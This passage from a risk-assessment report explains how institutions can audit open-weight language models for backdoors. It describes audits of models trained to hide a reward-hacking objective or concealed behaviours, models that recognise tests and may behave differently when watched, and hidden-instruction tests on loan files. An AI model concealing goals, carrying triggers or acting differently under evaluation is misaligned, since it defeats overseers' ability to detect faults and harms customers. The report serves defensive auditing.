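The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a bank would normally have none until someone had attacked it. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in a language model in 2024. What a bank can learn from an attack therefore depends on who planted the backdoor. If it came from poisoned web pages, a bank that kept its logs might work out the trigger afterward. But a developer or middleman could use a signature backdoor, and even many recorded attacks would not help the bank produce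 or predict new ones.

A bank can sometimes disable a backdoor it can't find. If Snoogle's signature is in the last digits of the loan amount, rounding every amount to the nearest hundred dollars destroys it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general defence that adds random noise to the input. They warn that it works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and that an attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that survives it.

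### How auditors did against planted faults

The proofs describe the best possible attacker, and experiments give a better idea of how well auditors find ordinary planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when that made the answers worse for users.

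Researchers planted a hidden aim in a model by first training it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned to exploit reward model biases in general.

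Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts, as a customer of a remote service would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. The three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents, and a bank with a downloaded model cannot do that.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. An institution buying an automated audit should therefore ask how many separate runs the price includes.

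Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools more widely in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An automated investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator. It did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, while tools for reading the model's internal activity helped less. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations.

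This seems to contradict the 2025 exercise, in which the team without the weights failed. The results probably differ because most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary conversation about the right topic, so varied prompts have a good chance of provoking them. A behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase would be much harder to find this way.

The auditors in both experiments also knew, or could reasonably assume, that there was something to find. A bank auditing Qwen doesn't know this, so if its auditors find nothing after a month, they can't tell whether to keep looking.

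### Models that recognise tests

An audit relies on a model behaving the same way in tests and in use, an assumption that is becoming less safe for the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

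In the worst case, this could make most of an audit worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and suspects one 96% of the time. Of 10,000 tests, only 400 would then provide any information about its behaviour in use. If all 10,000 came back clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be

3 / 400 = 0.75%

or about 375 failures a day at 50,000 uses, instead of 15.

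This calculation is probably far too pessimistic for a bank or hospital. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Alignment evaluations also often use invented situations, such as a password left in plain view, which are easier to recognise as tests than routine work is. If a hospital feeds the discharge tool real notes through its normal software, the model has little to distinguish the test from routine use. The problem is more serious for agents that can move money or change records, because institutions don't want to test them on live accounts and a simulated system may be obvious.

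The trend for auditing is still unfavourable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring might become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) later reported from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. These results concern the newest models, and open-weight models may show the same changes some months later.

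One advantage of open weights is that an auditor can interfere with the model's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A bank with a skilled team could try this on a downloaded model, but not on one it reaches through a remote service.

A backdoor's trigger can be as simple as the year in the prompt, so the backdoor can go undetected even if the model has no general ability to recognise tests. A tester can easily try later dates, but has to think of doing so.

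### When the developer cooperates

An audit can leave much uncertainty even when the model's developer cooperates, as Anthropic's work with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows. Cooperation should still make an audit much stronger, because the developer has the training data, internal records and staff who built the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the previous rating was "very low". It also says that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, which the company had not noticed at the time.

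Anthropic considered unknown, severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It made a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which resembles sleeper behaviour, saying only that the expected harm was low. It acknowledged that such misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

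*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

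The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing. Their main reason for reassurance is also hard to confirm by testing. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from those tests alone and had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

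METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as a bank has to trust an auditor whose working papers it can't read.

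A bank that downloads Qwen has the weights, which Jurkovic and colleagues did not use for their review. But it has no internal risk report, monitoring records or developer who will answer questions. The bank probably could not rule out hidden faults with more confidence than METR could.

### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about AI risk with a certificate. Institutions are most likely to receive ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, and neither covers the behaviour of a model's weights.

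ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether an organisation has AI policies, has assigned responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, manages its suppliers and corrects problems. The certificate applies to this management system within a stated scope, such as one department or product line. As with the Joint Commission's certification for hospitals, a vendor could pass while using a poisoned model.

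In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant writes a report on a service provider's controls rather than issuing a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed the framework. The report always covers security, and the provider can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

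For a bank that rents Kimi from a cloud provider, a Type 2 report is useful evidence that only authorised staff could replace the model's files during the period the report covers, but it is not evidence of how Moonshot trained the model. The bank should also read the list of exceptions and check that the service it uses is in scope, since the provider may have left out its newest AI products.

Semgrep argues that AI needs independent auditors who can directly examine the data, the filtering and the training stages. A certificate based on that examination would be far more informative than one issued without it, but most developers of open weights have not released what an auditor would need.

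### What an audit report can claim

An auditor can avoid most misunderstandings by stating exactly which version they tested, what access they had, where the test cases came from and which kinds of trigger they looked for. The institution should be wary of a report that concludes only that a model is "safe" or "free of backdoors".

| Claim | Can an audit support it? | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
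| "These are the files that Alibaba published" | Yes | A valid signature, or a matching hash from a trusted source |
| "The model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary alerts" | Yes, at 95% confidence | A random sample of real cases, reliable checking, and similar cases in future |
| "Imperfect English doesn't lower a claim's rating" | Yes, within a stated margin | The same claims submitted in different wordings |
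| "This phrase makes the model omit a drug" | Yes | Repeated tests with and without the phrase |
| "Someone planted this fault on purpose" | Rarely | Evidence from outside the weights, because similar faults can arise by accident |
| "A scan found no trigger of the kinds it covers" | Yes | The scanner's record on those kinds of trigger |
| "The model will behave in use as it did in the tests" | Only in part | Realistic tests, followed by monitoring of the live system |
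| "The model has no backdoor" | No | No existing test can establish this for a large language model |

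## What would a sound assessment look like in a bank, a hospital and an insurer?

An institution should rank each model by the harm it could do, check its origin, files and behaviour as far as is practical, and then restrict its use so that any fault the checks missed would cause only a loss the institution can bear. Most of this work is the same for open and closed models, and checking the weights is a fairly small part of it.

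In March 2026, 24 banks, insurers and other companies released an AI risk management toolkit through Project MindForge, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore leads. The toolkit includes a 173-page operational handbook and case studies from the banks DBS and Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). DBS ranks each use of AI by importance and tracks all its models in a central repository. It released its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases, with human oversight and strict controls on data.

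Ranking comes first because a bank like DBS has many AI systems to assess. Celent's *DBS's Responsible AI and Data Use Framework* (2025) counts over 800 models and more than 20 generative AI uses introduced in one year. At 400 hours of staff time each, those 20 uses would take 8,000 hours a year, the work of about five people.

### A bank that summarises loan files

The regional bank from the earlier sections receives 6,000 business loan applications a year for up to $250,000 each. A credit officer needs about 45 minutes to read one, and the bank hopes a one-page summary will save 30 of those minutes. It has found a model on Hugging Face that the uploader describes as a 4-bit copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The bank and its figures are invented, and the costs in the table are rough estimates that exclude any fine-tuning.

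| Step | Evidence to keep | Result that would stop the process | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the use | The request, the worst plausible harm and the alternatives considered | An ordinary tool would do the job as well | 12 staff hours |
| Establish origin | Publisher, exact version, licence, hashes and a comparison with the claimed parent | Weights that don't fit their claimed history | 16 staff hours and a few hours of computing |
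| Check the files | A list of files and formats, and a reviewed chat template | Code that nobody has read, or an unexplained instruction in the template | 8 staff hours |
| Test on past loan files | The pass mark, set in advance, with every summary and the reviewers' notes | More missed facts than in officers' own summaries | 250 staff hours and 50 hours on one graphics card |
| Scan for backdoors | The scanner's version, the triggers it covers and the phrases it proposed | A phrase that reliably changes what a summary includes | 40 staff hours and a day or two on a server |
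| Set permissions | Network rules, account rights and proof that blocked connections fail | The tool can't work without access to other systems | 60 staff hours |
| Accept the risk | A signed statement of what is unknown, with limits and an expiry date | Nobody responsible for loan losses will sign | 14 staff hours |

In a worked example on summarising documents, including loan applications, the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) rates summaries for everyday office work as potentially very low risk and summaries that feed into underwriting as high risk. LatticeFlow AI (2026) lists further factors from a Singaporean framework for AI agents, such as whether the bank can reverse an action and which outside systems the agent can reach. The loan tool takes no actions itself, but a bank can't easily recover money it has lent to a failing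 company. The bank ranks the use as high risk.

The bank also asks whether it needs AI at all. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American health care organisations, puts this question before vendor evaluation. The bank's accounting software already extracts the financial ratios, but someone still has to read the business plans and letters, so the request goes ahead.

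The upload fails at the next step, when the bank quantises Alibaba's original with the same software and settings and finds that the result differs from the uploaded weights in every layer. The uploader has probably fine-tuned the model as well, and doesn't reply when the bank asks what data they used. None of this is evidence of malice, but the bank has no reason to accept the uncertainty when it can make its own version.

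The bank therefore downloads Alibaba's files at a fixed revision, checks their hashes, fine-tunes the model on its officers' past summaries and quantises the result. The new model is still a derivative of a Chinese open-weight model, but the bank now knows every change made since Alibaba released it. The *Model Card Template* from the Free Law Project, a legal non-profit, has fields where the bank can record the base model, version, provider, licence and any later training.

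The file check is short because the bank accepts only safetensors files and the template that Alibaba published. A programmer reads the template and confirms that the model needs no extra Python code.

### Testing on the bank's own files

The bank sets aside 300 past applications that it did not use for fine-tuning. Before anyone sees the model's summaries, credit officers list the facts in each file that could change a lending decision, such as an unpaid tax bill. They then check two summaries of each file, the model's and the one an officer wrote at the time, without knowing which is which, and count how many of those facts each one omits. The officer's summary is included because people leave things out too. At 40 minutes a file, this takes 200 hours, and preparing the tests takes another 50.

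The Association of Banks suggests measuring how similar each summary is in meaning to its source. That could catch a summary that is off topic, but one that omits a single sentence about a tax bill would probably score almost as well as a complete one. The Association's advice to test suggestibility is more useful here. For example, an officer could ask for a summary of "this strong application" and check whether the summary leaves out the bad news.

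The association also advises setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The same file should then give nearly the same summary each time, so the bank can change one detail and see whether the summary changes. The bank makes 20 versions of each file. Some contain a hidden instruction to recommend approval, some replace a supplier in Ohio with one in Xinjiang or Taiwan, and others have later dates. At 30 seconds each, the 6,000 summaries take 50 hours on one graphics card. Software can compare them against the officers' lists and pass only the suspicious ones to a person.

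The bank must run all of these tests on the 4-bit version it intends to use. If the model follows an instruction hidden in an application, the bank should stop and fix the surrounding software before testing again.

The bank runs Microsoft's backdoor scanner on Alibaba's original model and on its own version before quantising it. It adds its own test for omitted facts. A clean result is weak evidence, because the model has more than twice as many weights as the largest in Microsoft's experiments. If money is short, the bank should cut this step before it cuts the tests on loan files, which measure faults the model almost certainly has.

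The Singaporean handbook would not have led the bank to these checks on weights. It is strongest on how people use a model, and it leaves four of the 14 risks it identifies, in areas such as third-party risk and cybersecurity, to other committees.

### Why limits on use carry much of the weight

Suppose the model does have a backdoor, and a fraud ring knows a phrase that makes it leave out bad news. The bank can limit the damage without ever finding the phrase. It uses summaries only for loans up to $250,000, and a second officer reads a random share q of those files in full before the bank pays. If the second officer always notices the omission and the bank then stops using the tool, the average number of fraudulent loans it pays first is

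(1 − q) / q

With q at 10%, the average is 9 loans, or $2.25 million if the bank recovers nothing. With q at 25%, it is 3 loans, or $750,000. If the second officer notices only 80% of omissions, a q of 10% is effectively 8%, and the average loss rises to about $2.9 million. Other credit checks would stop some of the applications and so reduce these losses, but an unlucky bank could lose more than the average.

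Reading 10% of the files takes 450 hours a year, and reading 25% takes 1,125. The bank can therefore weigh these hours against the reduction in loss without guessing how likely a backdoor is. It can't get a comparable figure from any detection method.

The remaining limits are ordinary security practice. The server has no route to the internet, and an engineer confirms this by trying to connect from it. The model can read one application at a time and write into one text box. It can't send email, open other customers' files or approve a loan. The software clears the model's memory between applications so that one applicant's document can't affect the next. Only two administrators can replace the weights, and the server checks the weights' hash whenever it loads them.

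An officer approves every loan and has to open the original documents first. The Association of Banks rates human review as moderately complex to set up, and a way for users to report bad summaries as less complex. The ratings don't measure cost, but user reporting is clearly worth having.

The bank also logs each input, summary, model version and approval. If the second officer finds a suspicious omission, staff can run earlier applications through a different model and compare the summaries. Rerunning a full year's files would take about 50 hours of computing and might reveal the ring's other loans. The logs contain confidential business information, so they need the same protection as the loan files.

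### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The head of business lending should sign off, because that person answers for loan losses. The team that built the tool shouldn't accept its risks, because it wants the tool to succeed. An independent validator and the head of security can each refuse approval. DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* describes a similar arrangement, in which a taskforce from several departments reviews pilots, and generative AI needs higher-level clearance than other AI.

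A useful statement of residual risk is specific. In it, the lending head would accept that the bank doesn't know what was in Alibaba's training data, that its scan covered only fixed phrases, and that someone who knew a trigger could hide facts from a summary. The statement would give the $2.25 million estimate and its assumptions, list the limits on use, and expire after 12 months. The bank could reasonably approve the tool on these terms. It would save up to 3,000 hours of reading a year, compared with 400 hours for the assessment and 450 hours a year for the second officer.

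### Monitoring, re-approval and exit

Approval covers one combination of weights, precision, template, standing instructions and software. If the bank changes any of them, it should at least rerun 100 of the test files. Officers have already listed the important facts, so this takes perhaps 17 hours. A new release of Qwen has to go through every step from origin onward. If the mortgage department wants the tool for household loans, the bank has to rank the use again, since the possible harm and the law are different.

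This depends on an accurate inventory. QA Financial reports that Singapore's regulator called in 2025 for a detailed, dynamic inventory of technology components, as part of stronger oversight of third-party and open-source software. For the loan tool, the bank should record each derivative model separately and link it to its parent, so that staff can trace a warning about Qwen to the right server.

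A missing tax bill could be due to the model, an unreadable scan or a hurried officer. In a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed that institutions classify incidents and near misses by source, such as the model, the data, human oversight or a third party. The company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, also proposed measuring how long institutions take to detect, contain and reverse an error. The bank could do both with a short form.

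According to Linklaters' summary, MindForge's executive handbook includes preparing monitoring and contingency plans before deployment. Euromoney's *AI in Banking Best Practices Playbook* goes further and advises banks to be ready to switch between language models, even during development. The loan bank can run a second model, from a developer in another country, on the same 300 files and use it for one week a year to check that the switch works. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take up to six months, but replacing the model in a tool that only fills a text box should take days. If both models failed, officers would go back to reading everything, which would take an extra 250 hours a month.

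### What changes for a hospital

Suppose the hospital also builds its discharge-summary tool from Alibaba's original files. The checks on origin, file formats and triggers stay much the same, but the ranking, the testers and the most important limit are different.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council divides uses into low, medium, high and critical impact. Clinical decision support is medium impact if clinicians make the final decision and validation catches the errors. Automated recommendations on drug doses are high impact. The hospital should rank its tool for drafting discharge summaries as high impact until it has shown that doctors catch omissions, which are hard to spot. After that, a medium ranking would fit, because a doctor signs each summary.

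The hospital can test whether doctors notice when a draft leaves out something important. Staff prepare 100 drafts from past stays, remove one important item from half of them, and give all 100 to doctors with the usual records and time pressure. If the doctors miss many of the removed items, the hospital can't count their signature as a strong safeguard. The test puts no patient at risk and, at ten minutes a draft, takes about 17 hours of doctors' time. The pharmacists' check of drug lists described earlier would take another 75 hours for 300 past stays, at 15 minutes each.

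The best limit is to have conventional software, not the model, produce the drug list by copying it from the pharmacy's records. The software can also fill in follow-up appointments and pending test results, leaving the model to write only the account of the hospital stay. A hidden instruction to omit blood thinners would then have no effect on the list. The doctor still has to check the list because the pharmacy's records can be wrong. The model could also still leave a serious event out of its account.

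The hospital's file should include the doctors' results, the pharmacists' comparison and a record of which parts of each summary the model wrote. If doctors still miss too many omissions after the redesign, the process should stop. The chief medical officer should accept the remaining risk, because it is a risk to patients. The hospital should begin with one ward and have a pharmacist check every discharge there for the first months. An error can be harder to undo here than a bad loan is at a bank, because a patient may have a stroke before anyone notices it.

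The council's guide excludes applications that a hospital develops itself and calls for a separate framework for them. A hospital that builds on downloaded weights can use the guide's impact levels, but the guide doesn't cover its whole process. The guide allows small and rural hospitals to start with a basic set of questions for vendors. For a hospital without engineers who can maintain a model, buying a finished product is probably safer.

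### What changes for an insurer

Suppose a car insurer buys claims software from a vendor. A model in the software reads each claim and sends it either to fast payment or to a human handler. The vendor hosts the software, and the insurer can't inspect the weights or see which model it uses.

The council's guide rates fraud detection that automatically denies claims as high impact. The insurer can reduce that impact by never letting the model deny a claim. It can also cap fast payments at $2,000 and have handlers review a random 5% of them. A claimant who knew a trigger could still steal small amounts for a while, and honest customers could face delays.

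The *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025) from ITFA, a trade finance association, describe a widening knowledge gap between vendors and financial institutions. The contract is the insurer's main means of closing that gap. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it’s too late*, Jeannie Pumphrey, a risk manager with long experience of outside suppliers, calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards. An insurer can borrow the example notice periods below, which come from the health council's guide.

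| Contract term | What to ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the base model | Exact model, version and developer, and everyone who changed the weights since | It doesn't reveal what the developer trained into them |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for ordinary updates and 72 hours for security patches, with a right to delay or reject them | A vendor that runs one version for all customers may be unable to keep an old one |
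| Testing rights | A test copy of each new version, and permission to send prompts without the product's own instructions | Tests miss a trigger that nobody tries |
| Incident reports | Notice within 24 to 48 hours, and help with the investigation | The vendor can report only what it has noticed |
| Exit | 12 to 18 months' warning before the product ends, data back within 30 days in a usable format, and help with the move | The insurer still needs a tested replacement |

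Vendors often refuse to describe their training data. According to Fintech News Singapore, the MindForge handbook's alternatives are a promise to pay for certain losses, testing by the institution itself, or a review by a trusted outsider. For insurance claims, testing seems the most valuable, because the insurer learns how the product treats its own customers. A promise to pay helps only after the harm has happened, and money can't fully repair a reputation for treating people unfairly.

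An outside review supports conclusions only about what it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to obtain a provider's existing reports and confirm that those reports cover the environments where the provider trains its models.

The handbook also includes an "AI Card", a standard form on which a vendor describes its model, intended use, limits, monitoring and training data. The insurer should attach the completed card to the contract and keep it with the test results for each version. It should decide in advance which gaps it will tolerate. If the vendor will neither name the base model nor allow independent tests, the insurer should stop the purchase.

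For the initial test, handlers could review 500 past claims in about 80 hours, and software could resubmit the same claims in different wordings. The insurer should then send a fixed set of 200 old claims through the product every week. If their routing suddenly shifts, the vendor may have changed something without notice. The weekly check is useful because, as Fintech News Singapore notes, vendors can add AI to an existing product in a routine update, and many contracts don't require them to announce it. The head of claims accepts the remaining risk, and the insurer restarts the assessment after a major change of model.

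### Is it worth the cost compared with a closed model?

The main disagreement is whether an institution should do all this for open weights when it could buy a closed model from a company that signs a contract. Supporters of closed models can point out that the vendor has the training data and internal records, runs its own filters, and can fix a fault for every customer at once. The vendor also has a reputation and assets to lose.

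However, a customer can inspect less of a closed model. Manoles (2026), in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*, argues that banks can't examine the training data of such models and that a vendor may update one without notice. Manoles works for Thomson Reuters, which sells risk products to banks, but the argument is sound. A bank with open weights can at least freeze the version it tested and scan it later with better tools.

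The contract may also be worth less than it appears. Vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a closed model cost $5 per million tokens and each loan file had 60,000 tokens, the regional bank would pay

6,000 × 0.06 × $5 = $1,800 a year

and could recover roughly that much after a $2.25 million fraud. The contract's other terms, such as notice of changes and limits on the vendor's use of data, matter more to this bank than compensation.

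By the same calculation, a closed model can be cheap at low volume. At $100 an hour, the three steps specific to open weights (origin, files and the backdoor scan) cost $6,400. Hosting costs more. Lv and colleagues put the cost of a model this size in Chinese hospitals at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, or very roughly $14,000 to $42,000. If the hardware lasted four years and an engineer spent 170 hours a year on it, the bank would pay about $24,000 a year to run its own model. Closed fees of 30 cents a file would reach that amount only at 80,000 files a year.

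The closed model is cheaper for this bank, and the cost of checking weights is not the main reason. The bank should host its own model only if its loan files can't leave the building or if it badly needs a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. Revolut and OCBC, by contrast, could each pay for a thorough assessment out of a small part of their savings. Revolut cut its coding bill to a tenth by hosting GLM, and OCBC expected $3 million in cloud fees for a single application.

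A closed model can also miss a tax bill or follow an instruction hidden in a business plan, so the bank would still need the tests on past files, the $250,000 limit and the second officer. The second officer's 450 hours a year cost $45,000, which is more than either model costs.
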